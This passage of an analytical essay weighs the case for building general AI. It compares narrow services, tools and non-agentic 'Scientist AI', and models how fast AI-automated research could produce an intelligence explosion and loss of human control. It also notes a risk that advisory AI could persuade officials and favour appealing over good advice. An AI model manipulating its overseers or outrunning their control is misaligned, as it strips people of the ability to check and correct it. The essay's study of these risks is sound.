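| --- | --- | --- |
| **A keeps simple nets** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A uses sonar** | 8, 1 | 2, 2 |

Before the discovery, only the top left outcome was possible. Now A earns more with sonar whatever B does, getting 8 instead of 6 if B does not use it and 2 instead of 1 if B does. The same is true for B. Both therefore use sonar, the fish stocks collapse, and each country earns 2. Neither government has made a mistake, and as with sugar imports, a better forecast would not help.

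Learning more about existing choices can have the same effect. Gaskell's *Can More Knowledge Be A Bad Thing?* gives the example of face masks. Suppose wearing a mask causes 2 units of discomfort, and everyone believes it gives the wearer 3 units of benefit. Two people who meet will both wear one. Scientists then discover that a mask gives the wearer only 1 unit of benefit but gives the other person 5. If both people are selfish, they stop wearing masks and each gets 0, whereas each got 4 (1 + 5 − 2) when they were mistaken.

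According to Gaskell (2025), Basu and Weibull urge policymakers and the public to adopt rules and moral commitments before a discovery causes a disaster. They do not want scientists to stop making discoveries. In the fishing example, a fine of 3 for using sonar would be enough to keep both countries using nets. A country would then earn 5 with sonar and 6 with nets if the other used nets, and −1 with sonar and 1 with nets if the other used sonar. AGI might help to draft such an agreement or watch for cheating, if both countries trusted it.

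Some discoveries also remove a conflict. If fish farming earned each country 9 whatever the other did, neither would bother with sonar. Solar power has slightly reduced the conflict over climate change. The cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, and governments that would never have paid much to cut emissions now build solar plants because they are cheap.

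AGI would presumably speed up both helpful and harmful discoveries, and nobody can tell in advance which will come first. Rules against the harmful ones have often come late. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, but the treaty that bans countries from making and keeping chemical weapons came into force only in 1997.

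## Whether these purposes need a general system

Hopes for cures and better policies would not justify building AGI if either narrow systems or tools that never act on their own could achieve the same results.

Generality and agency are easy to confuse. A general system can do many kinds of task, while an agent pursues goals by acting on its own. A self-driving car is a narrow agent, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions is fairly general but hardly an agent. The leading AI companies want both properties in one system, and the main alternatives would avoid that combination in different ways.

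### Three alternatives to an AGI agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that many separate services could do everything people want from AGI. Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is translation, where the system receives a text and its task ends when it returns the translation. An excellent translation system might need to know history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use this knowledge only to translate.

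Drexler expects AI to automate more and more of the tasks that people do. AI research consists of such tasks, so AI will also automate the work of building AI services. Once some services can build new ones on request, the collection can take on any task, and no single system needs broad goals of its own. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", serves the same function as the "G" in AGI, for "general".

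Aguirre reads the letters AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to keep companies from building systems strong in all three, at least until people know how to control them, and to regulate other combinations less strictly. For example, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, is very capable but narrow. Under his proposal, developers of a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove them careless. Governments would also cap the computation used to train a model, initially at 10²⁷ operations. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth as much computation as OpenAI's GPT-4, so the cap would not affect programs like it.

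He admits that developers who push one of the three properties very far tend to raise the others, and events have since supported him. In March 2025 he wrote that autonomy still lagged behind, but by September 2026 OpenAI's agents could work on the Navier–Stokes problem for days.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants powerful AI that isn't an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out a research plan for a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part produces theories that might explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It weights the theories by Bayes' rule:

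P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T)

P(T) is how plausible theory T was before the data D came in, and P(D | T) is the probability of D if T is true. Each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves P(T), so ten extra bits make the theory 1,024 times less plausible. Bengio and colleagues expect this to count against any theory that contains a hidden agent, because describing the agent's goals takes extra bits.

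Such a system could also choose experiments by looking for the one that should most reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely, so that deciding between them takes one bit of information. If one predicts that a drug will work in 90% of mice and the other predicts 10%, testing one mouse yields 0.53 bits on average. If the predictions are 60% and 40%, it yields only 0.03 bits. The system would recommend the first experiment, and people would carry it out and add the result to the data.

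| Proposal | Medicine | Policy | Understanding people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drexler's services | Different systems automate different research tasks, and people oversee them | List options with their likely costs, benefits and risks, and leave the choice to leaders | Predict what people would approve of, using news, fiction, law and advice columns |
| Aguirre's tools | Give biologists, chemists and medical researchers better instruments | Look for ways out of stalemates over climate change or antibiotic resistance, and mediate disputes | Help opposing groups understand each other's real concerns |
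| Bengio's Scientist AI | Proposes theories and the most informative experiments | Estimates the probability of an outcome, including harm | Builds theories of how people behave |

Only Scientist AI is meant to explain people. Drexler's models would predict people's approval, much as Centaur predicts their choices. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system doesn't have to be an agent to model one, just as a zoologist can predict how a wolf hunts without hunting.

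Scientist AI would be harder to use for policy. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it what would happen if nobody acted on its answer. But a published forecast of a bank run can cause one, so a finance minister needs to know what will happen after she has read the forecast and newspapers have printed it.

All three proposals keep a good deal of generality, so their arguments are mainly against building general agents. A complete set of Drexler's services would match people across most cognitive tasks, so it would arguably be AGI, and he calls it general intelligence. Aguirre would allow a clever, general system that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues think narrow systems might be enough for most research, but where a problem needs broader creativity, they suggest training the narrow system with the help of a more powerful, general Scientist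 AI.

People could also turn these tools into agents. Bengio and colleagues say Scientist AI would become one if its answers and new observations were fed back into its next question. They also think people might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a dangerous one. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outperform tools, partly because a system that chooses its own data and experiments can learn faster. Customers may also pay more for a system that earns money without supervision than for one that waits for instructions. This is a good reason to expect companies to sell agents, but it doesn't show that medicine needs them. Drugs take so long to develop that asking a person to approve each important step would add little delay.

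### Critics of AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a research goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they name six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Illusion of Consensus | People use the same word for different goals and seem to agree |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague goals make it hard to say what an experiment tested or what would prove it wrong |
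| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Researchers treat a goal as purely technical when it also depends on political and ethical choices |
| Goal Lottery | Luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal that has too little merit |
| Generality Debt | Developers rely on a system's flexibility and put off deciding what it is for |
| Normalized Exclusion | The people a system affects, and experts from other fields, have no say in its goals |

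Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* contrasts Amodei's Nobel Prize standard with one from Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Suleyman's standard illustrates the first trap, because a system could meet it by trading shares without helping any patients.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many at once and let more people help choose them. Hendrix (2025) interviewed three members of the group in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* One, Margaret Mitchell, used to work at a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was to help people. Researchers can watch people use a device to check whether it helps them.

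In the same interview, Blili-Hamelin said that the bad-science problems exist independently of AGI, so abandoning the term would not remove them. The group supports its claim that AGI makes the traps worse mostly with examples, rather than by comparing projects that pursue AGI with projects that don't. They also consider the reply that better definitions would solve the problem, such as the levels of AGI that Google DeepMind researchers have proposed, modelled on the levels of automation in cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can't rule out that such efforts will help, but they think there is too much hype around the word for a careful definition to remove.

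Of the traps the paper describes, generality debt is the most relevant to judging the reasons for AGI. It means using a broad goal to put off specific decisions. "AGI will cure disease" leaves open which disease, whose data and which trials, while a project to develop a tuberculosis vaccine has to answer those questions at the start. But this critique is about how to direct research, and it doesn't show that AGI, if built, would be less useful than narrow systems.

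The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *On Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay written in response to a charitable fund's contest, that AI has succeeded at cancer screening and protein folding partly because developers could tell success from failure, both in training and afterwards. In replies to a reader, she adds that nobody has a list of all the cognitive tasks that interest people, and that nobody can define success for some of them, such as ethics. She concludes that people should not try to build AGI, because they have no good reason to expect it to be useful.

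One answer is that people can recognize general intelligence without an exact test. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues compare people, who clearly have it, with a pocket calculator, which clearly doesn't. This helps decide whether a system is AGI, but Douglas also wants to know whether it would be useful. A better answer is that people can test a general system on one task at a time. A hospital can check whether a general model reads scans correctly without deciding whether it is AGI. Where nobody can define success, as with a fair tax system, a narrow adviser would have the same problem.

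Even tests of specific abilities can mislead. In the Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Amelia Hardy says it is hard to know whether AGI tests measure what people care about. For example, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, answered more than a quarter of the questions on a very hard mathematics test, but OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to its data. The proofs of 2026 are better evidence, because nobody already had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that could have leaked.

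### The case for generality

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off blood to the fingers. He got the idea by reading papers from two fields whose researchers rarely cited each other. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was unusually thick, and papers on diet reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. A small trial published in 1989 found that fish oil helped some patients tolerate cold.

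Many problems cross fields like this, and a system that has read everything could look for large numbers of such links. However, finding them depends more on broad reading than on the full range of human abilities. Swanson and a colleague later built a narrow program, Arrowsmith, to help researchers find more of them.

Generality also helps with tasks that look narrow. Translating "bank" correctly may require working out whether the story is about fishing or money. At the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation, human judges put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, in the top group for most language pairs, ahead of many systems built only for translation. A general model can also learn a new task from a few examples, while a narrow system may need thousands.

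Drexler expected translation to need broad knowledge, but he didn't expect so much of the progress to come from general language models. In a later review, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he writes that his model still fits AI development quite well, although the technology has "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He has a point, because companies now sell one general model as many services. But the abilities of all these services come from one training run, which makes it harder to limit what each service can do.

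#### Mathematics

General models have overtaken specialized ones most clearly in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In 2025 language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI took that year's problems in ordinary English, worked within the students' time limits and each scored 35 points, enough for gold.

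Those were different problems, so a fairer comparison is with Seed-Prover, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance that writes proofs in Lean. It scored 30 points on the 2025 problems in three days. The general models were faster and scored higher, but people had to check their proofs, while a computer could check Seed-Prover's. Google DeepMind had also given its model extra training on mathematical solutions, so it was more specialized than an ordinary chatbot. In the proofs of 2026, general models found the arguments and Lean checked them.

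#### Biology

The results in biology are more mixed. In 2025 Google released TxGemma, a language model tuned for drug research, and tested it on 66 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. TxGemma matched or beat the best specialized model on 50 of them. It covers many tasks in one field but is far from AGI, so a model may get most of the benefit of breadth well before it is fully general.

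Specialized programs still lead in predicting protein structures. A general language model can explain what a protein does, but a researcher who wants the positions of its atoms uses AlphaFold or a similar program. These programs learn from protein sequences and known structures, and much of what they learn isn't in anything people have written. A general model can help the researcher by running AlphaFold, but it doesn't replace AlphaFold.

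#### Forecasting

Whether a general or a specialized system forecasts better depends on the subject. Specialized systems lead in weather forecasting. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, learned from decades of weather records. It beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of the measures its makers tested and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes. A chatbot that answers a question about tomorrow's weather gets the forecast from a system of this sort.

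The best systems for forecasting elections, wars and court cases are general language models with additions, because almost any fact might matter. But extra training on forecasting still helps. In 2025 Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on questions from a prediction market. It matched the accuracy of o1, OpenAI's leading model of late 2024, and its probabilities were more reliable.

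In all three fields, some of the strongest results come from combining a broad model with something specialized, such as extra training, a proof checker or a weather model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, combines a general model with an automatic test to discover algorithms. The model proposes programs and the test selects the best ones, much as Ashby's machine would have. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4×4 tables of numbers in 48 steps, where the best previous general method, from 1969, needed 49.

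### What each purpose requires

#### Understanding the mind

Understanding the mind is the purpose with the strongest case for a general system, because generality is part of what people want to explain. The same person can cook dinner, follow an argument and comfort a friend, and switch between these in seconds. Allen Newell complained in a 1973 essay that psychologists were studying one small effect after another and that the results would never add up to a theory of the whole mind. He wanted them to build complete models, including single programs that could do many different tasks.

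Drexler's services could match people at every task without doing much to explain the mind. They would be useful evidence only if the mind is also a collection of specialized parts, as Marvin Minsky suggested in *The Society of Mind* (1986). A researcher could then ask whether the services divide up the work the way people's brains do.

However, a general model of the mind doesn't have to be as capable as a person. Newell's later program Soar used one set of mechanisms for many tasks, and psychologists could compare it with people even though it was far less capable. Greater ability can even be a drawback, as with Centaur's memory for 256 digits. Douglas also doubts that AGI would resemble human thought, because people learn what matters from pain, love and grief, and she thinks AI can't have such emotions. If she is right, AGI would leave out much of what people want to know about themselves.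 Understanding the mind therefore requires models that are broad in the way people are, which AGI might not be.

#### Improving policy

Policymaking requires broad knowledge, because a decision about housing also affects health, schools and traffic, but it has less need for an agent. The simulated citizens, the Habermas Machine and the forecasting systems all use general language models for limited jobs, and people decide what to do with the results. Drexler argues that leaders will want people to keep making these decisions. Speed matters in tactics, but the quality of a decision matters more in strategy, and a system that could make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead.

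Drexler may be too confident about this. Keeping AI as a tool leaves the final decision to people but doesn't stop the AI from persuading them. A minister who follows its advice for five years without regretting it may stop reading the alternatives. Drexler himself expects that competition could favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

Eryk Salvaggio, another member of Blili-Hamelin's group, told Hendrix that an AGI that "solved" politics would end democracy, because arguing over what to do is part of democracy's purpose. A narrow system that settled the argument would do the same damage, so his objection is to handing over the decision. A general system that only gave advice could avoid that objection.

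#### Disease, poverty and climate change

Researchers can cure one disease without AGI. The drug zasocitinib, for example, came from software for designing molecules. But people who hope to end disease have thousands of conditions to deal with. Doctors recognize about 7,000 rare diseases, most of which have no approved treatment. If each needed its own system, and each system took 20 specialists two years to build, the work would take 280,000 person-years. AI could build the narrow systems, as Drexler proposes, though that AI would itself need to be quite general. Researchers could also make tools like AlphaFold, which helps with almost any disease in which a protein matters, and would then need far fewer than 7,000 systems.

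Reducing poverty is a different reason to want a broad system. A small textile factory in a poor country may have no engineer, accountant or lawyer, and a problem in any of these three areas can hold it back. One system that gave adequate advice in all three could help more than a system that excelled in only one. It would not have to match the best people in every field or act without permission, and some existing chatbots already come close to providing this kind of help.

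Climate change involves some fairly specific technical problems, such as improving batteries and making carbon removal cheaper, and narrow systems can search for suitable materials. Getting governments to agree is harder. Aguirre thinks tools could help with this too, by modelling each country's incentives and finding commitments that all of them would keep. An AGI agent might find a better agreement, but governments would still have to sign it.

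Aguirre accepts that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He replies that people can wait until AGI is safe, and that almost everyone will still get the benefits, but he doesn't say how long the wait would be. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during a ten-year delay, or some 7% of the number alive today. AGI would not have prevented all of those deaths, and narrow tools would prevent some of them. "Almost everyone" is therefore accurate for a delay of ten years, but not for one of fifty.

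## Whether a fast takeoff is possible

Aguirre's advice to wait until AGI is safe depends on its builders having time to stop and check. They might not have time if AI systems became good enough at AI research to turn AGI into superintelligence within months.

In 1965, I. J. Good gave the original argument for expecting a fast takeoff. His ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

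An intelligence explosion is not certain, because improvements may also get harder to find. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. However many generations followed, the machines would never be more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion would continue only if the machines' ability to find improvements grew faster than the difficulty of finding them.

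### Sudden or continuous progress

The best-known dispute about takeoff is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, and Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings. In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted that world output would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, although world output now takes more than twenty years to double.

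Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a slightly worse design can have almost none of the effect. The first nuclear reactor could nearly sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so in 1942, but a reactor that nearly works provides no useful power. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, but they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI systems from affecting the economy much, so he thought it might grow at an ordinary rate until an AI system suddenly killed everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about barriers to adoption in hospitals, but they take it as a reason to expect a gradual transition.

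Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting animals for their ability to build technology, whereas companies try to make every AI system as useful as they can. The evidence so far supports him on this point, since Anthropic already earns billions from systems that are well short of superintelligence. But gradual progress can still be fast and dangerous. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

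### Brains, culture and the limits of imitation

Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that better brains explain most of the difference between people and chimpanzees. In 2024 Pearson asked whether people instead get most of their generality from absorbing what their society already knows. If so, an AI system trained on human writing might quickly catch up with society and then have little left to absorb. To get further, it would have to make its own discoveries, which takes much longer than reading about them.

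Some psychological evidence supports this idea. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to about a hundred chimpanzees and a hundred children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning from other people. But society cannot be the whole explanation. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son, and in the nine months she lived with them she never learned to say a word.

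A fairly small change in the brain may therefore have allowed people to start accumulating knowledge. That would support Yudkowsky's claim that a small change in design can have an enormous effect. But language models can already learn from what people have written, so AI may have made this jump.

One reply to Pearson is that people discovered everything society knows, so machines that could make discoveries as people do would add to that knowledge. Millions of copies could share each discovery at once. AI has also gone beyond human knowledge where it can check its own results. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

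Pearson's worry is more convincing in fields where nobody can score answers automatically. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), suggests that performance in such fields may level off even with unlimited computing power. A better theory of how people became so capable would help settle this, so understanding the mind would also help people forecast takeoff.

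### When research by AI would speed up

Researchers often simplify the question by considering software alone, because a new chip factory takes years to build. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and let C be all the research effort so far. A simple rule connecting them is

A = C^r

The exponent r measures the returns to software research, as the number of times efficiency (A) doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort (C). If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so C grows at a rate proportional to A.

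To double A, the researchers have to multiply C by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI researchers now work twice as fast in total. Dividing the first number by the second shows that each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

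| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 10 days | 1.7 years |

If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work. If r is above 1, progress speeds up, and the idealized model fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time. With r = 1.5 and a first doubling that takes 6 months, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, so all of them would finish within about 29 months of the start (6/(1 − 0.79)).

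The values MacAskill and Moorhouse used for the ideas production function imply an r of about 0.3 (0.75/2.4) for technology as a whole, so software research would need unusually high returns for its r to reach 1.

The model also measures the quantity of AI work rather than its quality, and a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability would not be a superintelligence. Ord calls this growth in quantity a labour explosion. He thinks the model may understate what is possible, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer.

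### What would get in the way

No real process can double infinitely many times, and several things could slow this one much earlier. The first is limited computing power for experiments, since AI researchers have to train models to test their ideas. Suppose thinking and experiments each account for half of research effort, and the amount of experimenting stays fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then multiplies research effort by only about 1.4 (the square root of 2), and progress speeds up only if r is above 2. More efficient software would lower that threshold again by letting the same chips run more experiments, but results from small models don't always hold for large ones.

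Some improvements are also useful only with more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that one part of training became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If that pattern continues, AI researchers could discover better methods that nobody yet has the computing power to use.

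AI may also be good at improving only some of the software. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. If training depends on two processes, making one almost free does not reduce the cost of the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls.

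In Ord's analysis, the time AI takes to make an improvement and use it in the next round of research also limits the speed of a takeoff. Rewriting the program that runs a model might take seconds, while training a new model takes months and designing a new way to make chips can take decades. If successive rounds took 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years. If they took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit. If no round could take less than a month, at most twelve would fit into a year.

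Ord concludes that growth to infinity is harder than the usual equations suggest. But people could lose control long before growth reached infinity. In his example, AI that made research only ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year.

Computing power can also grow, because companies can spend the money AI systems earn on more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other research produce explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this growth if automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough. But building data centres takes time and permission. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 of them in the United States in the first three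 months of 2026.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how much better software became with how much effort went into it. Both are hard to measure, especially the effort. For language models, researchers at Epoch AI used the number of published papers on language processing as a rough measure of effort. That count misses work that companies kept secret and ideas from other parts of AI. Some of their estimates of r were above 1 and others were below it.

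Estimates differ for other kinds of software. An Epoch AI estimate for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8, while estimates for programs that recognize images were higher. Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and colleagues at Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, have used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before. At 3.6, if the first doubling took six months, all the doublings would together take about 15 months. An estimate this uncertain is little help in judging how likely a fast takeoff is, but it does mean that nobody can safely rule one out.

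All these figures come from research by people, whose numbers grew fairly slowly. If many AI systems suddenly began doing research, they might duplicate each other's work more, which would lower r. But they might also coordinate better, since copies of one system can share everything they learn.

### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic has the most detailed public figures on the automation of AI research and development. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems completed 26% of this work at the company with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure warrants caution.

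Yet Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the other 74% unchanged, progress would be at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half of the work. This calculation leaves out the help AI gives people with the rest, and any experiments nobody would have run without it. Still, it shows why AI's share of the work could rise very quickly without much effect on the pace, and why the effect could then grow sharply, up to a limit of 10 times the original pace if AI did 90% of the work.

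Other measures suggest that AI is helping more with research, but they are hard to convert into speed. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In April 2026 a Claude model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, while models from 2025 had managed 50%.
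- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The study of software releases showed that more code doesn't always mean more progress. The second result is more interesting because many people expected AI to write code but not to choose which experiments to run. However, it comes from Anthropic's own test. In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which suggests that AI's gains on other tests may not carry over to the work that matters most for takeoff.

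### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and eight other economists tried to combine the evidence into one number. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale based on many different tests. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. Their condition for progress to keep speeding up without any more people or computing power is roughly

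r × g × 6.5 > 1

Here g is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1. So g has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each point has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

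To see how close AI is to this, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Early coding tools gave programmers no clear benefit, but by 2026 Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4/16 ≈ 0.087). Multiplying 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 gives 0.56, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

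Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from people rating their own productivity, and thinking is only part of research. If the true figure were twofold, the strength of the feedback would be only 0.28.

But two other assumptions could make the result too low. In one estimate the economists cite, software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and each point would have to add only about 7%, which is less than the 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If almost all of the gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points added about 17%. The economists also think the effect of each point is rising. So their finding that the feedback is not yet strong enough is a reasonable guess about the recent past, but we can't infer much from it about 2027.

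Two of the nine called their calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organization that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. They said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

They also distinguish a narrow acceleration from a broad one. AI might improve quickly at tasks with answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, without improving as much at messier work. It could then set off an explosion in software efficiency and still be no better than people at running a clinical trial or negotiating a treaty.

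### The warning of 28 September

The paper by Chan and colleagues makes the most prominent case for taking a fast takeoff seriously. Its 22 authors include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced models. They think years of AI progress might then happen in months or less.

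The Chinese journalist 董静 (Dong Jing) reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that estimates of r, a measure of the returns to research, are between about 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and these returns continued, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

The simple model gives a similar answer, but only with favourable numbers. If the first doubling takes six months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 19 months with r = 1.9, 26 months with r = 1.5 and 50 months with r = 1.2. A first doubling of four months would cut the 26 months to about 17. So even within Chan and colleagues' range, takeoff could be too fast for most parliaments to pass a law, or it could last several years.

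The researchers acknowledge that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The paper is not entirely independent of the economic models, because the economist Anton Korinek helped to write both it and the simulation that showed explosive growth within six years. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that want investors to believe in rapid progress, but they signed in a personal capacity, and calling for government supervision would be an unusual way to attract investment.

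Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues mostly answer different questions, though they may seem to disagree. Cunningham's group estimated how strong the feedback is while people still do most of the research, whereas Chan's group asked what would happen once AI does all of it. If the remaining human work is the bottleneck, one would expect weak feedback now, and removing that bottleneck could suddenly strengthen the feedback. But if computing power for experiments turned out to be the next bottleneck, full automation would bring only a brief spurt.

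Ord doubts that measurements taken now can settle which of these will happen. Feedback that is strong at one level of ability can weaken at the next, and when r is near 1, a small error in estimating it reverses the forecast. He suggests companies should also report how long each cycle of training a model and using it to build the next one takes. A steady fall from six months to three and then to six weeks would be an early sign of a fast takeoff, even if nobody had agreed on how to measure intelligence.

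## How each purpose changes with the speed of takeoff

The case for AGI depends partly on what happens after someone builds it. AI might stay near human level, reach superintelligence over years, or reach it within months.

| Purpose | No takeoff | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding the mind | Researchers can compare a human-level system with people for as long as they like | Researchers can compare people with a series of systems, each more capable than the last | The human-level stage ends before researchers can finish a study |
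| Improving policy | Governments get a capable adviser and have time to learn its faults | Governments learn from use, though their rules lag behind | Advice arrives faster than institutions can act on it |
| Ending disease, poverty and climate change | AI works like a large number of extra researchers | The extra researchers also keep getting better | Discoveries could come almost at once, if people control the system |

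### What each purpose gains or loses

Psychologists could learn a lot from a system that stayed near human level, because they would have time to change parts of it, run it again and recruit people for comparison. A slow takeoff would also give them a series of systems to compare, much as they compare children of two, four and six to see which abilities appear together. The later systems would probably be less like people, as Centaur's memory for digits suggests.

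In a fast takeoff, AI might be near human level for only a few months, while a psychology study often takes a year or more. But developers can save a copy of every system, so if people kept control, they could study the human-level copies later. A fast takeoff would then delay this research rather than prevent it.

A superintelligence might also explain the mind to people directly. It could read every study, notice patterns that psychologists had missed and propose a theory. People would still have to understand the theory. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that a machine can be right without teaching anyone much, though a superintelligence might be a far better teacher. No program can check a theory of memory as Lean checks a proof, so people would also have to test the theory's predictions on volunteers, which would be slow but possible.

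This answers the worry about lost time well, but it changes the reason for building AGI. Turing and Craik hoped to learn from a machine that works as the mind does. A superintelligent psychologist would not have to think like a person. Understanding the mind would become another problem, like curing cancer, that extra cognitive capacity might solve.

Of these purposes, improving policy suffers most from a fast takeoff. When AI improves over years, officials can see what goes wrong and change the rules, as the EU did between the 2021 draft of its AI law and the final version in 2024. A six-month takeoff would have ended while the EU was still discussing its first draft. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

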